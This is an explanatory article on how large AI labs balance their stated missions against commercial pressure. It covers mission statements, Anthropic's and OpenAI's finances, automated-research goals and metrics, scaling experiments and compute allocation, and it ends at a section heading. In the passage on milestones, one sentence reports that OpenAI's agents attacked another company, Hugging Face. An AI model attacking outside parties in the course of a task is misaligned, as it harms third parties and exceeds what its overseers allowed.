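# Research missions and commercial competition inside large AI labs

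## What are the large AI labs trying to do, and why do they need customers?

A large AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The main American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Each sells products, or builds them for a parent company that does. Each also states a long-term mission that goes well beyond selling software. Several describe that mission in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though the labs define it differently. Pursuing these missions takes compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres, and the largest labs now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. Donors have never funded research on that scale, so the labs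 rely on investors, parent companies and customers, who want something in return.

### The missions as written

| Lab | Stated purpose | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity | Independent public benefit corporation, on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026 |
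| Google DeepMind | To build AI responsibly, to benefit humanity | Division of Google, whose parent is Alphabet |
| Meta | To bring everyone a "personal superintelligence", AI beyond human ability that works for its user | Division of a company that lives on advertising |
| xAI | To understand the universe | Part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, under the name SpaceXAI |

A public benefit corporation is a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

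In the mission statements in its 2016 and 2017 filings, reviewed by Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI. Willison (2026) shows in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the 2024 version kept little more than a single sentence and did not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that this omission will make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards to account for safety. He has a point about the formal text, but OpenAI still discusses safety elsewhere. *Built for broad benefit*, also by OpenAI, puts the same mission sentence straight after a demand that powerful systems remain safe and subject to human control.

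The most specific promise any of the five has made is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI did not specify who would judge whether a rival is safety-conscious or who would estimate the odds. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, lists the promise and the rest of the Charter as having survived the restructuring. OpenAI did not repeat the promise in the principles it published in April 2026, according to a comparison reposted in index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter also contains a less famous and much more expensive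 commitment to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI held that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

An outsider could hardly tell from any of these texts whether a lab had succeeded. OpenAI's success depends on what counts as AGI, and on whether "benefits all of humanity" means that every person gains or that people gain on average while some lose. Anthropic doesn't use the term AGI, and "development and maintenance" has no end point, so the company could fail at its purpose but never complete it. Google DeepMind also promises to benefit humanity and to act responsibly, but sets no standard for either. Meta's aim is easier to check in one respect, since anyone can count users, but no agreed test exists for superintelligence, and what each user gets differs from what happens to a society in which everybody has it. xAI names no beneficiary, so its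 scientists could learn a great deal about the universe without making anybody better off.

None of the five sets a date or states how much danger would be acceptable on the way. Securities law obliged Anthropic to write about risk at length in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The filing requires directors to balance stockholders' money, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit purpose, but does not rank them. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* highlights the filing's admissions that Anthropic cannot assure investors it will achieve its purpose and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". The newspaper found these warnings remarkable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same pages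 and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company.

When Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised not to give in to business pressure and to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to have confidence in the systems' safety (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This is a firmer commitment than the mission text, but Anthropic still decides how long is necessary.

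### How a lab makes a model, and what the steps cost

Work on a new model starts with experiments. Researchers train many small models to test ideas about design, data and training method. Many of the ideas fail, and researchers use the results to predict what will work at full size.

Pre-training comes next. The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, processes an enormous body of text, code and images, repeatedly predicting the next small unit of the material. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. When a lab trains its next main model, pre-training is the core of the flagship training run, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

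After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, people write example answers and rate the model's attempts. The model also works through a very large number of tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result.

The last step is inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. A lab pays for a training run before the model has any customers, then pays for inference every time someone sends a request.

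Anthropic is the only one of the five labs whose accounts are open enough to show how it divides its spending. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks that sum down. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, at most 27% of the total, compared with up to 44% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million, and that training, research and the company's internal use of Claude cost at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total. The estimate combines experiments, pre-training and post-training, so it doesn't show which of the three cost most.

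Revenue from Claude covers the cost of running it. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partners' fees and marketing as well. Research on the next models uses up what remains. Serving costs were low partly because Anthropic had fewer chips than its customers wanted to use, and not only because of efficiency.

### How a research mission came to need revenue

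OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid this dependence. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reproduces an email that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sent to Elon Musk in 2015, before the company was founded. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world. OpenAI was therefore competing from the start with Google, one of the richest companies in the world.

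OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but it could not keep up with Google on donations. Its backers had pledged $1 billion in 2015 and gave far less. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit to try to pay market prices for compute and researchers while keeping the largest gains, if AGI ever produced them, out of private hands. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Any returns above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year.

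The sums OpenAI needed soon outgrew its capped-return structure. In 2025, when it explained why it wanted to restructure again, OpenAI wrote that making its services broadly available "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars" and might eventually require trillions. It added that it could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, and had to limit use and run its systems slowly. That autumn it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in its current public benefit corporation. The reasoning is consistent with the Charter. If OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to fulfil its mission, and being there costs this much, then it needs investors. But the argument depends on the premise that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, and competitors can make that more expensive at any time by spending more themselves.

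### What the labs earn and what they owe

Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.96 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, according to an amended S-1 of 2 November cited in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the swing mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

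Many headlines report a much larger loss. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $94.3 billion of that loss is an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that investors can swap for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that when the company's value rises, the notes become worth more to their holders, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss. Business Today wrongly attributed most of the first-half loss to the cost of data-centre computing instead of this charge.

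Compute and infrastructure still cost Anthropic about $18.8 billion over the nine months, more than half of it in the third quarter. These costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58%.

By 10 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest stretches to 2045. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity. The Los Angeles Times also counts a deal of up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI as non-cancellable, but Tom's Hardware reports that either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the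 initial periods end in early 2027. SpaceXAI, Musk's company, builds Grok, so it is renting chips to a rival lab. Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments, and many can stop spending at any time. The five biggest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Investors have covered some of the difference. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its share offering had closed. The offering, one of the largest on record, raised about $91.6 billion before fees, and a private sale of shares to seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, raised another $26.0 billion. Mowshowitz put the company's cash before the offering at $131 billion. Together, these sums are a little over a quarter of what Anthropic has committed to spend. The rest has to come mostly from customers, unless investors are willing to put in similar amounts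 several more times.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so its figures rest on weaker evidence. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, which draws on investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, reported that third-quarter revenue rose by roughly half to $10 billion, while the operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives the same revenue figure, citing a person familiar with the matter. The operating loss is "adjusted" to exclude employees' pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Journal's. Including that pay would bring the loss to about $13.5 billion.

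The two companies' revenues are also not quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, as the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out. This difference narrows the gap in sales by an unknown amount, but it doesn't come close to explaining the gap in losses.

According to figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The rest pay nothing but still use compute. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT, which Altman had earlier described as an undesirable last resort.

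Google DeepMind and Meta's lab can draw on their parents' advertising income, and neither parent publishes a separate profit and loss account for its lab. These labs are under less pressure to sell their models, but they have to persuade their parent company that the models are worth the money. A few newer labs have tried to do without customers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, saying it would keep research free from short-term commercial pressure. Within a year investors valued it at $30 billion, when it had about 20 employees and no revenue. It shows that a lab can raise money without customers, though so far on a small scale. The $5 billion that the chipmaker Nvidia planned to invest in it in July 2026 is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year alone.

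At the labs that do sell, revenue pays for research, and research produces the better models that customers pay for. But serving customers takes the same people, compute and time as research. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and customers want more of it than the company has. Chips that are answering customers' requests are unavailable for experiments, and engineers who spend a month making a product reliable have less time for open scientific questions.

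## How does "build general intelligence" become a research programme?

A research programme is a set of funded projects meant to advance a lab's mission. To turn the mission into projects, leaders have to define the goal precisely enough that someone could tell when it has been reached, and they need a theory of what today's systems lack. They then put most of the money into a few large bets on how to supply it. Each bet gets a team, a person who answers for it, and milestones with tests. Someone periodically reviews the results and decides whether to continue the project, merge it into another or end it.

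OpenAI's current plan follows this pattern fairly closely. Its Charter defines AGI by the work that AI could do. Its leaders expect AI that can do AI research to speed up everything else, and *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that they have made such a system the company's "North Star" for the next few years. The project combines OpenAI's work on reasoning models, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Its milestones are an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, runs the main research team, and Greg Brockman, the president, runs the organisation that turns research into products. The reviews are the part outsiders see least, though OpenAI has closed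 a robotics team twice and given reasons both times.

Most of the rest of the programme depends on what the lab thinks is missing. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that big new ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it. A lab that believes this will spend its money on compute, engineers and tools that make experiments faster. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for human-level intelligence, and a lab that shared his view would fund very different projects. Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case somebody will have to invent a new architecture.

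### Definitions that labs can plan with

OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google describes it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that neither company specifies which humans. They could be the best person at each task, an average person or a person picked at random, and these are very different targets.

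A lab that plans by OpenAI's definition will test its models on tasks that people get paid for. Programming is an obvious place to start, because it pays well and a computer can check much of the result. Unpaid work, such as looking after a sick parent, hardly counts. Fletcher and Khan describe a version of the definition with a clearer test, proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. "Transformative AI" arrives when agents can pass for half of all jobs, with better-paid jobs counting for more. Leaked documents showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had used a cruder threshold of $100 billion in profits in their partnership. Profits can be audited, but a company could reach that figure with a good advertising business and no general intelligence.

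Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels. Chatbots came first, followed by "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people do, agents that take actions, "innovators" that help to invent things, and finally AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The scale is useful for planning because it puts the work in order, and OpenAI then released reasoning models in 2024 and agents in 2025. But the reported scale had no tests for deciding when a model had reached a level, which makes it hard to place a model that occasionally helps with an invention but is too unreliable to book a trip.

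In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris tried to define thresholds for general intelligence. They rated systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is rated "Virtuoso" in a narrow field, but the general systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

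Morris and her colleagues judged systems by what they can do, not how they do it. They also treated generality as either narrow or general, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). With only two categories, a lab may get no credit for doubling the number of fields its model can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five grades of generality instead, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the original two. Neither change settles which tasks systems should be judged on, and whoever picks the tasks strongly influences the result.

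In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris. It starts from human psychology instead of a list of jobs, and divides intelligence into ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test a model on tasks for each ability, give the same tasks to a representative sample of people, and see where the model falls in the human range. Many of the tests don't exist yet, and the post announcing the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), also launched a public competition to build some.

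The new framework gives a lab a profile of strengths and gaps, which is more useful for planning research than a single level. It also changes the comparison group from skilled adults to a cross-section of the public. A model could beat the median member of the public at a legal reasoning task and still be much worse than the median lawyer, so a result on one scale can't be treated as a result on the other.

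| Planning definition | What it leads a lab to measure | What the lab can neglect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Success at paid tasks | Unpaid work, and the ability to learn something new |
| OpenAI's reported five levels | The most advanced kind of work a model can do | How reliably it does the simpler kinds |
| DeepMind's levels (2023) | Rank among skilled adults on a range of non-physical tasks | Physical work, and how a system reaches its answers |
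| DeepMind's cognitive framework (2026) | Ten abilities, compared with a cross-section of people | Whether the abilities add up to finished work |

### OpenAI's automated intern and researcher

Sam Altman announced both goals, an automated research intern and an automated researcher, in a livestream in October 2025. He called them the "core thrust of our research program", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI said on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher, which is described more loosely, is supposed to work under human supervision and advance both deep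 learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", according to Heaven.

Much of OpenAI's published evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Several teams noticed that fewer colleagues came to their office hours for help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

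Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points out that the 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea counts as a full workday. OpenAI's supply of compute also grew over the period, so the figures don't show how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

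The claim about the intern depends instead on whether agents can finish research tasks that last several days, and OpenAI published less evidence on this. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are a day's work at most, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

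None of this contradicts the definition, because an intern works under direction. But the definition is lenient, since OpenAI set no minimum success rate for meeting the goal, and OpenAI measured the results itself. It has probably built its intern on a generous reading of the definition, though a stricter reading could reasonably require more.

The larger aim behind both goals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human help. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay when the company released figures reporting progress on its main research goal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

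### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic describes the same outcome mainly as the continuation of a trend in its own work. It says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models, and that with enough compute this points towards a system able to design its own successor. It also says that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, and that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or pause.

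In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much AI research and development has been delegated to AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale comes from the research institute Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Using internal work records, including Slack messages, Anthropic estimated that 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

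This share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, but the slow parts still limit the total. This has already happened at Anthropic, where people could not review code fast enough once Claude was writing most of it.

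Anthropic acknowledges that labs have no standard method for this measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier attempt, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. The staff survey Anthropic relied on was small and its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how badly people answer surveys of this kind. METR added that AI could speed up research a great deal before it automates research completely, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument. Work records are better evidence than employees' impressions, but Anthropic still chooses the records and the judge. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from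 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, public knowledge of the whole subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

OpenAI's 3.1 and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they can't show which lab is ahead. Both companies find that people still choose what to work on. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produce. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other cases,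 where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions came out better only about 20% of the time.

### From small experiments to the flagship run

In experiments on small models, researchers compare recipes, which are combinations of model design, data and training settings. They usually judge a recipe by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Some loss is unavoidable because no one could predict every word of a text. The rest, called excess loss, often falls by about the same proportion each time compute increases tenfold, over a fair range of sizes.

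Here is an invented example with two recipes, each tested at 0.1% and at 1% of the compute planned for the flagship run.

| Share of planned compute | Excess loss, recipe A | Excess loss, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (measured) | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 1% (measured) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 10% (projected) | 0.320 | 0.331 |
| 100% (projected) | 0.256 | 0.280 |

Recipe B has the lower excess loss in both experiments. But when compute rose tenfold, A's excess loss fell from 0.50 to 0.40, or 0.80 of its earlier value, while B's fell from 0.46 to 0.39, or about 0.848. Full scale is two more tenfold increases away. If both rates hold, A overtakes B at roughly 2.7% of the planned compute, and at full scale A reaches 0.40 × 0.80² = 0.256 while B reaches 0.39 × 0.848², about 0.280. A team that picked the winner of its small experiments would then have the wrong recipe.

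The prediction is fragile, however. Any two points fit a constant rate perfectly, so they can't show whether the rate is constant. If A's true result at 1% were 0.413 instead of 0.40, an error of about 3%, B would come out ahead at full scale. Testing both recipes at 10% would help, but it would use another fifth of the compute planned for the flagship run. Labs therefore test recipes at several small sizes and repeat some runs before they commit.

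Extrapolation can fail even when researchers measure everything correctly. A recipe may do well in small runs because of settings that don't suit larger models. The larger run may use up the best data, so researchers have to repeat it or add worse data. Training can become unstable at a size nobody has tried, and a wrong estimate of the minimum loss distorts the whole curve. Loss is also a proxy for what the lab wants. A model that predicts text slightly better may be no better at fixing software after post-training, or may cost too much to serve to customers.

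Anthropic has reported a failure of this sort. It gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It compared the weak supervisor's performance with that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and scored the agents on how much of the gap they closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

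According to OpenAI, when an idea does hold up, researchers still have to write evaluations that can detect the improvement, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, and look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training before merging it into a core training run. Failure at any of these steps can delay the whole process. A flagship run also combines many changes that different teams tested separately, and two good changes can interfere with each other, so someone has to decide which ones go in rather than leaving it to individual researchers.

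### Bottom-up and centrally directed research

In bottom-up research, scientists choose many of their own questions and leaders adopt what works, while in centrally directed research, leaders choose the goals and assign people to them. Every large lab does some of both, but labs have shifted towards central direction as flagship training runs have become more expensive.

Google used to have two AI labs with different habits. Google Brain, which began inside the company in 2011, gave researchers a lot of freedom, and several of them helped invent the transformer in 2017. DeepMind, a London company Google bought in 2014, more often put large teams on goals its leaders had set, such as beating a champion at Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. By 2022 the two labs were building separate families of large language models, so Google was duplicating its most expensive work when OpenAI released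 ChatGPT, which was based on the transformer.

In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged the labs into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. He gave them a first joint project, a series of models that could handle text, images and other kinds of data. The first Gemini models appeared that December. The speed suggests that the merger helped, although Google might have managed something similar by ordering the two labs to cooperate. It doesn't show that central direction is better at finding ideas. No manager in 2016 could have asked researchers for the transformer, which wasn't published until 2017. Central direction helps most when researchers broadly know the next step and it is too expensive for separate teams to duplicate.

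OpenAI's robotics team is a harder case. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, traces it to 2016, when OpenAI planned a robot that could do basic housework. Researchers trained the controls in simulation, where failures don't break anything, and then moved them to real hardware. They kept changing the simulated friction, weights and other physical properties so that the controls would work in unfamiliar conditions. In 2019 the team showed a robotic hand manipulating a Rubik's Cube. It kept working, with some mistakes, when researchers tied some of its fingers together and disturbed it with a toy giraffe.

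OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later attributed the decision to a shortage of data from robots and a more efficient path to AGI by other methods. OpenAI increasingly focused on language models, which led to ChatGPT. In hindsight the decision looks good, at least as a way to allocate limited money.

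Shao dates OpenAI's second robotics team to 2024, when the company announced a partnership with the robot maker Figure that lasted until February 2025. 宋 says the team lasted only 166 days from Altman's announcement of OpenAI Robotics in 2026, when the company advertised 19 jobs. Shao and 宋 were probably timing different events. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports Altman saying that the team grew out of an existing research programme on simulating the world, which also took in the staff of Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

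In November 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had broken up its robotics team. The researchers joined Chen's main research group, and the hardware and applied staff moved to Brockman's organisation. OpenAI told Fortune that this would speed up its robotics work. At the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on models like Sora, which must partly capture how objects move to make realistic video. They then found that they could use general models, including OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, directly on robots.

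Some evidence supports this. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) reports that in a simulation study by Nvidia, an agent based on Astra succeeded at 74.8% of object-handling tasks, against 51% for the best specialised robotics model. 宋 adds that this score came from a set-up that used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that Astra scored 66.3% when it generated the output directly. Simulated objects are also easier to handle than real ones. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that large language models are slow and run on remote servers, so the robot needs a constant connection. He thinks small specialised models running on the robot's own computer still have a use.

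OpenAI also had a financial reason. It was losing money heavily and preparing for a possible share offering, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". OpenAI had already announced that it would discontinue Sora, and Sora's head, Bill Peebles, left within weeks of that announcement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). An outsider can't tell how much the robot results mattered and how much the money did. A central review let OpenAI move people quickly to the approach its leaders believed in. But robotics researchers now work inside the organisation whose general models they might otherwise have challenged, so OpenAI may take longer to notice if the theory is wrong.

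### Do milestones replace the mission?

OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, pursues it through automated research, and cites the number of hours its agents run as part of its evidence of progress. Each step makes sense on its own, but agent hours are only distantly related to the mission of benefiting all of humanity. Fletcher and Khan argue that a company's definition of AGI affects what observers measure, what the company prioritises and which problems it can put off. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to using AGI as the field's guiding goal at all. Willison (2026) wrote "I think it's their new AGI" about recursive self-improvement when OpenAI published its September figures.

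OpenAI replies that the milestone serves the mission. It argues that an automated researcher could lower the cost of advanced AI for everyone, and could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous systems as well as on making models more capable. OpenAI also denies that these benefits commit it to rapid self-improvement, and says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Although the deadline for the intern was approaching, it paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. Burnell and colleagues argue more generally that without a clear framework for measurement, people make subjective claims about AGI, nobody can track progress properly, and responsible governance becomes harder.

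They are right that a lab with no milestones would be harder to hold accountable. The same figures also serve as a warning, since governments worried about self-improving AI need to know how much of the research AI already does. But these points only justify measuring progress, and the objection is to what the labs have chosen to measure. Neither company's automation figures would change if the gains went to a small group of people or if alignment research fell behind. Anthropic did publish, alongside its index, that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, it cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of a lab's attention to safety. OpenAI says that automated research will advance its mission "if it is done responsibly". It has set a date for the automated researcher, but *Research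 acceleration* contains no comparable milestone for alignment.

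## Who decides which research gets the computing power?

How a large AI lab allocates its computing power determines which research gets done. Researchers need chips to test almost any idea about a modern model, and a lab can't always get more of them quickly, even if it has the money. The price of renting Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, and established suppliers now insist on contracts of several years. In the short run, a lab mostly has to divide the chips it already has.

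In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google, photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to work on the problem but concluded that he could never get enough compute for it at Google, as he recounts in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). He left and founded a start-up to work on it.

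Four kinds of work use the same chips: serving users, training the flagship model, exploratory research and safety research. These categories overlap. An experiment may begin as exploration and become preparation for the flagship run a month later, and a safety team that tests the flagship model may use compute from the flagship's budget. The percentage a lab gives for any one category therefore depends on how it classifies such work.

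### Who does the dividing

The labs publish very little about how they allocate computing power, so most of what outsiders know comes from interviews, often with people who have left. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Leaders there have refused even a vice-president's requests.

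Google Brain, one of the two labs that Google merged in 2023, used to run an internal market for chips. Each researcher received credits to spend, and the price of chips rose and fell with demand. Anna Goldie, a former Google researcher, remembers people pooling credits and borrowing from teammates who were on holiday or asleep. A market like this lets researchers back ideas that their managers doubt. It worked when models were small enough that a meaningful project needed little compute.

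Google still keeps a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but Dai says supply is tight whenever the company is training a large model. In 2024, one training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people gave up on their work. Google's search and cloud businesses also want the chips. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has said that leaders focus on giving Google DeepMind what it needs to build leading models.

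Google has a formal process for allocating computing power, but co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it and moves compute to projects he thinks are important, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times carried. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until he became its chairman in August 2026, was frustrated by how little computing power went to long-term research, which, if true, suggests that he could not decide the allocation on his own.

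Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of compute. The company uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia interchangeably, according to an interview summary in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*. That should make it easier to move capacity between research and customers.

At Meta and SpaceXAI, the groups competing for computing power can include a rival lab. SpaceXAI rents chips to Anthropic, and Meta considered doing the same but decided against it for now.

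Managers can also steer research without giving orders. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says that some researchers at top labs work on language models even though their real interests are in other areas, because working on the big training run gets them compute and promotions, while other work may get them no chips at all.

### What the labs use it for

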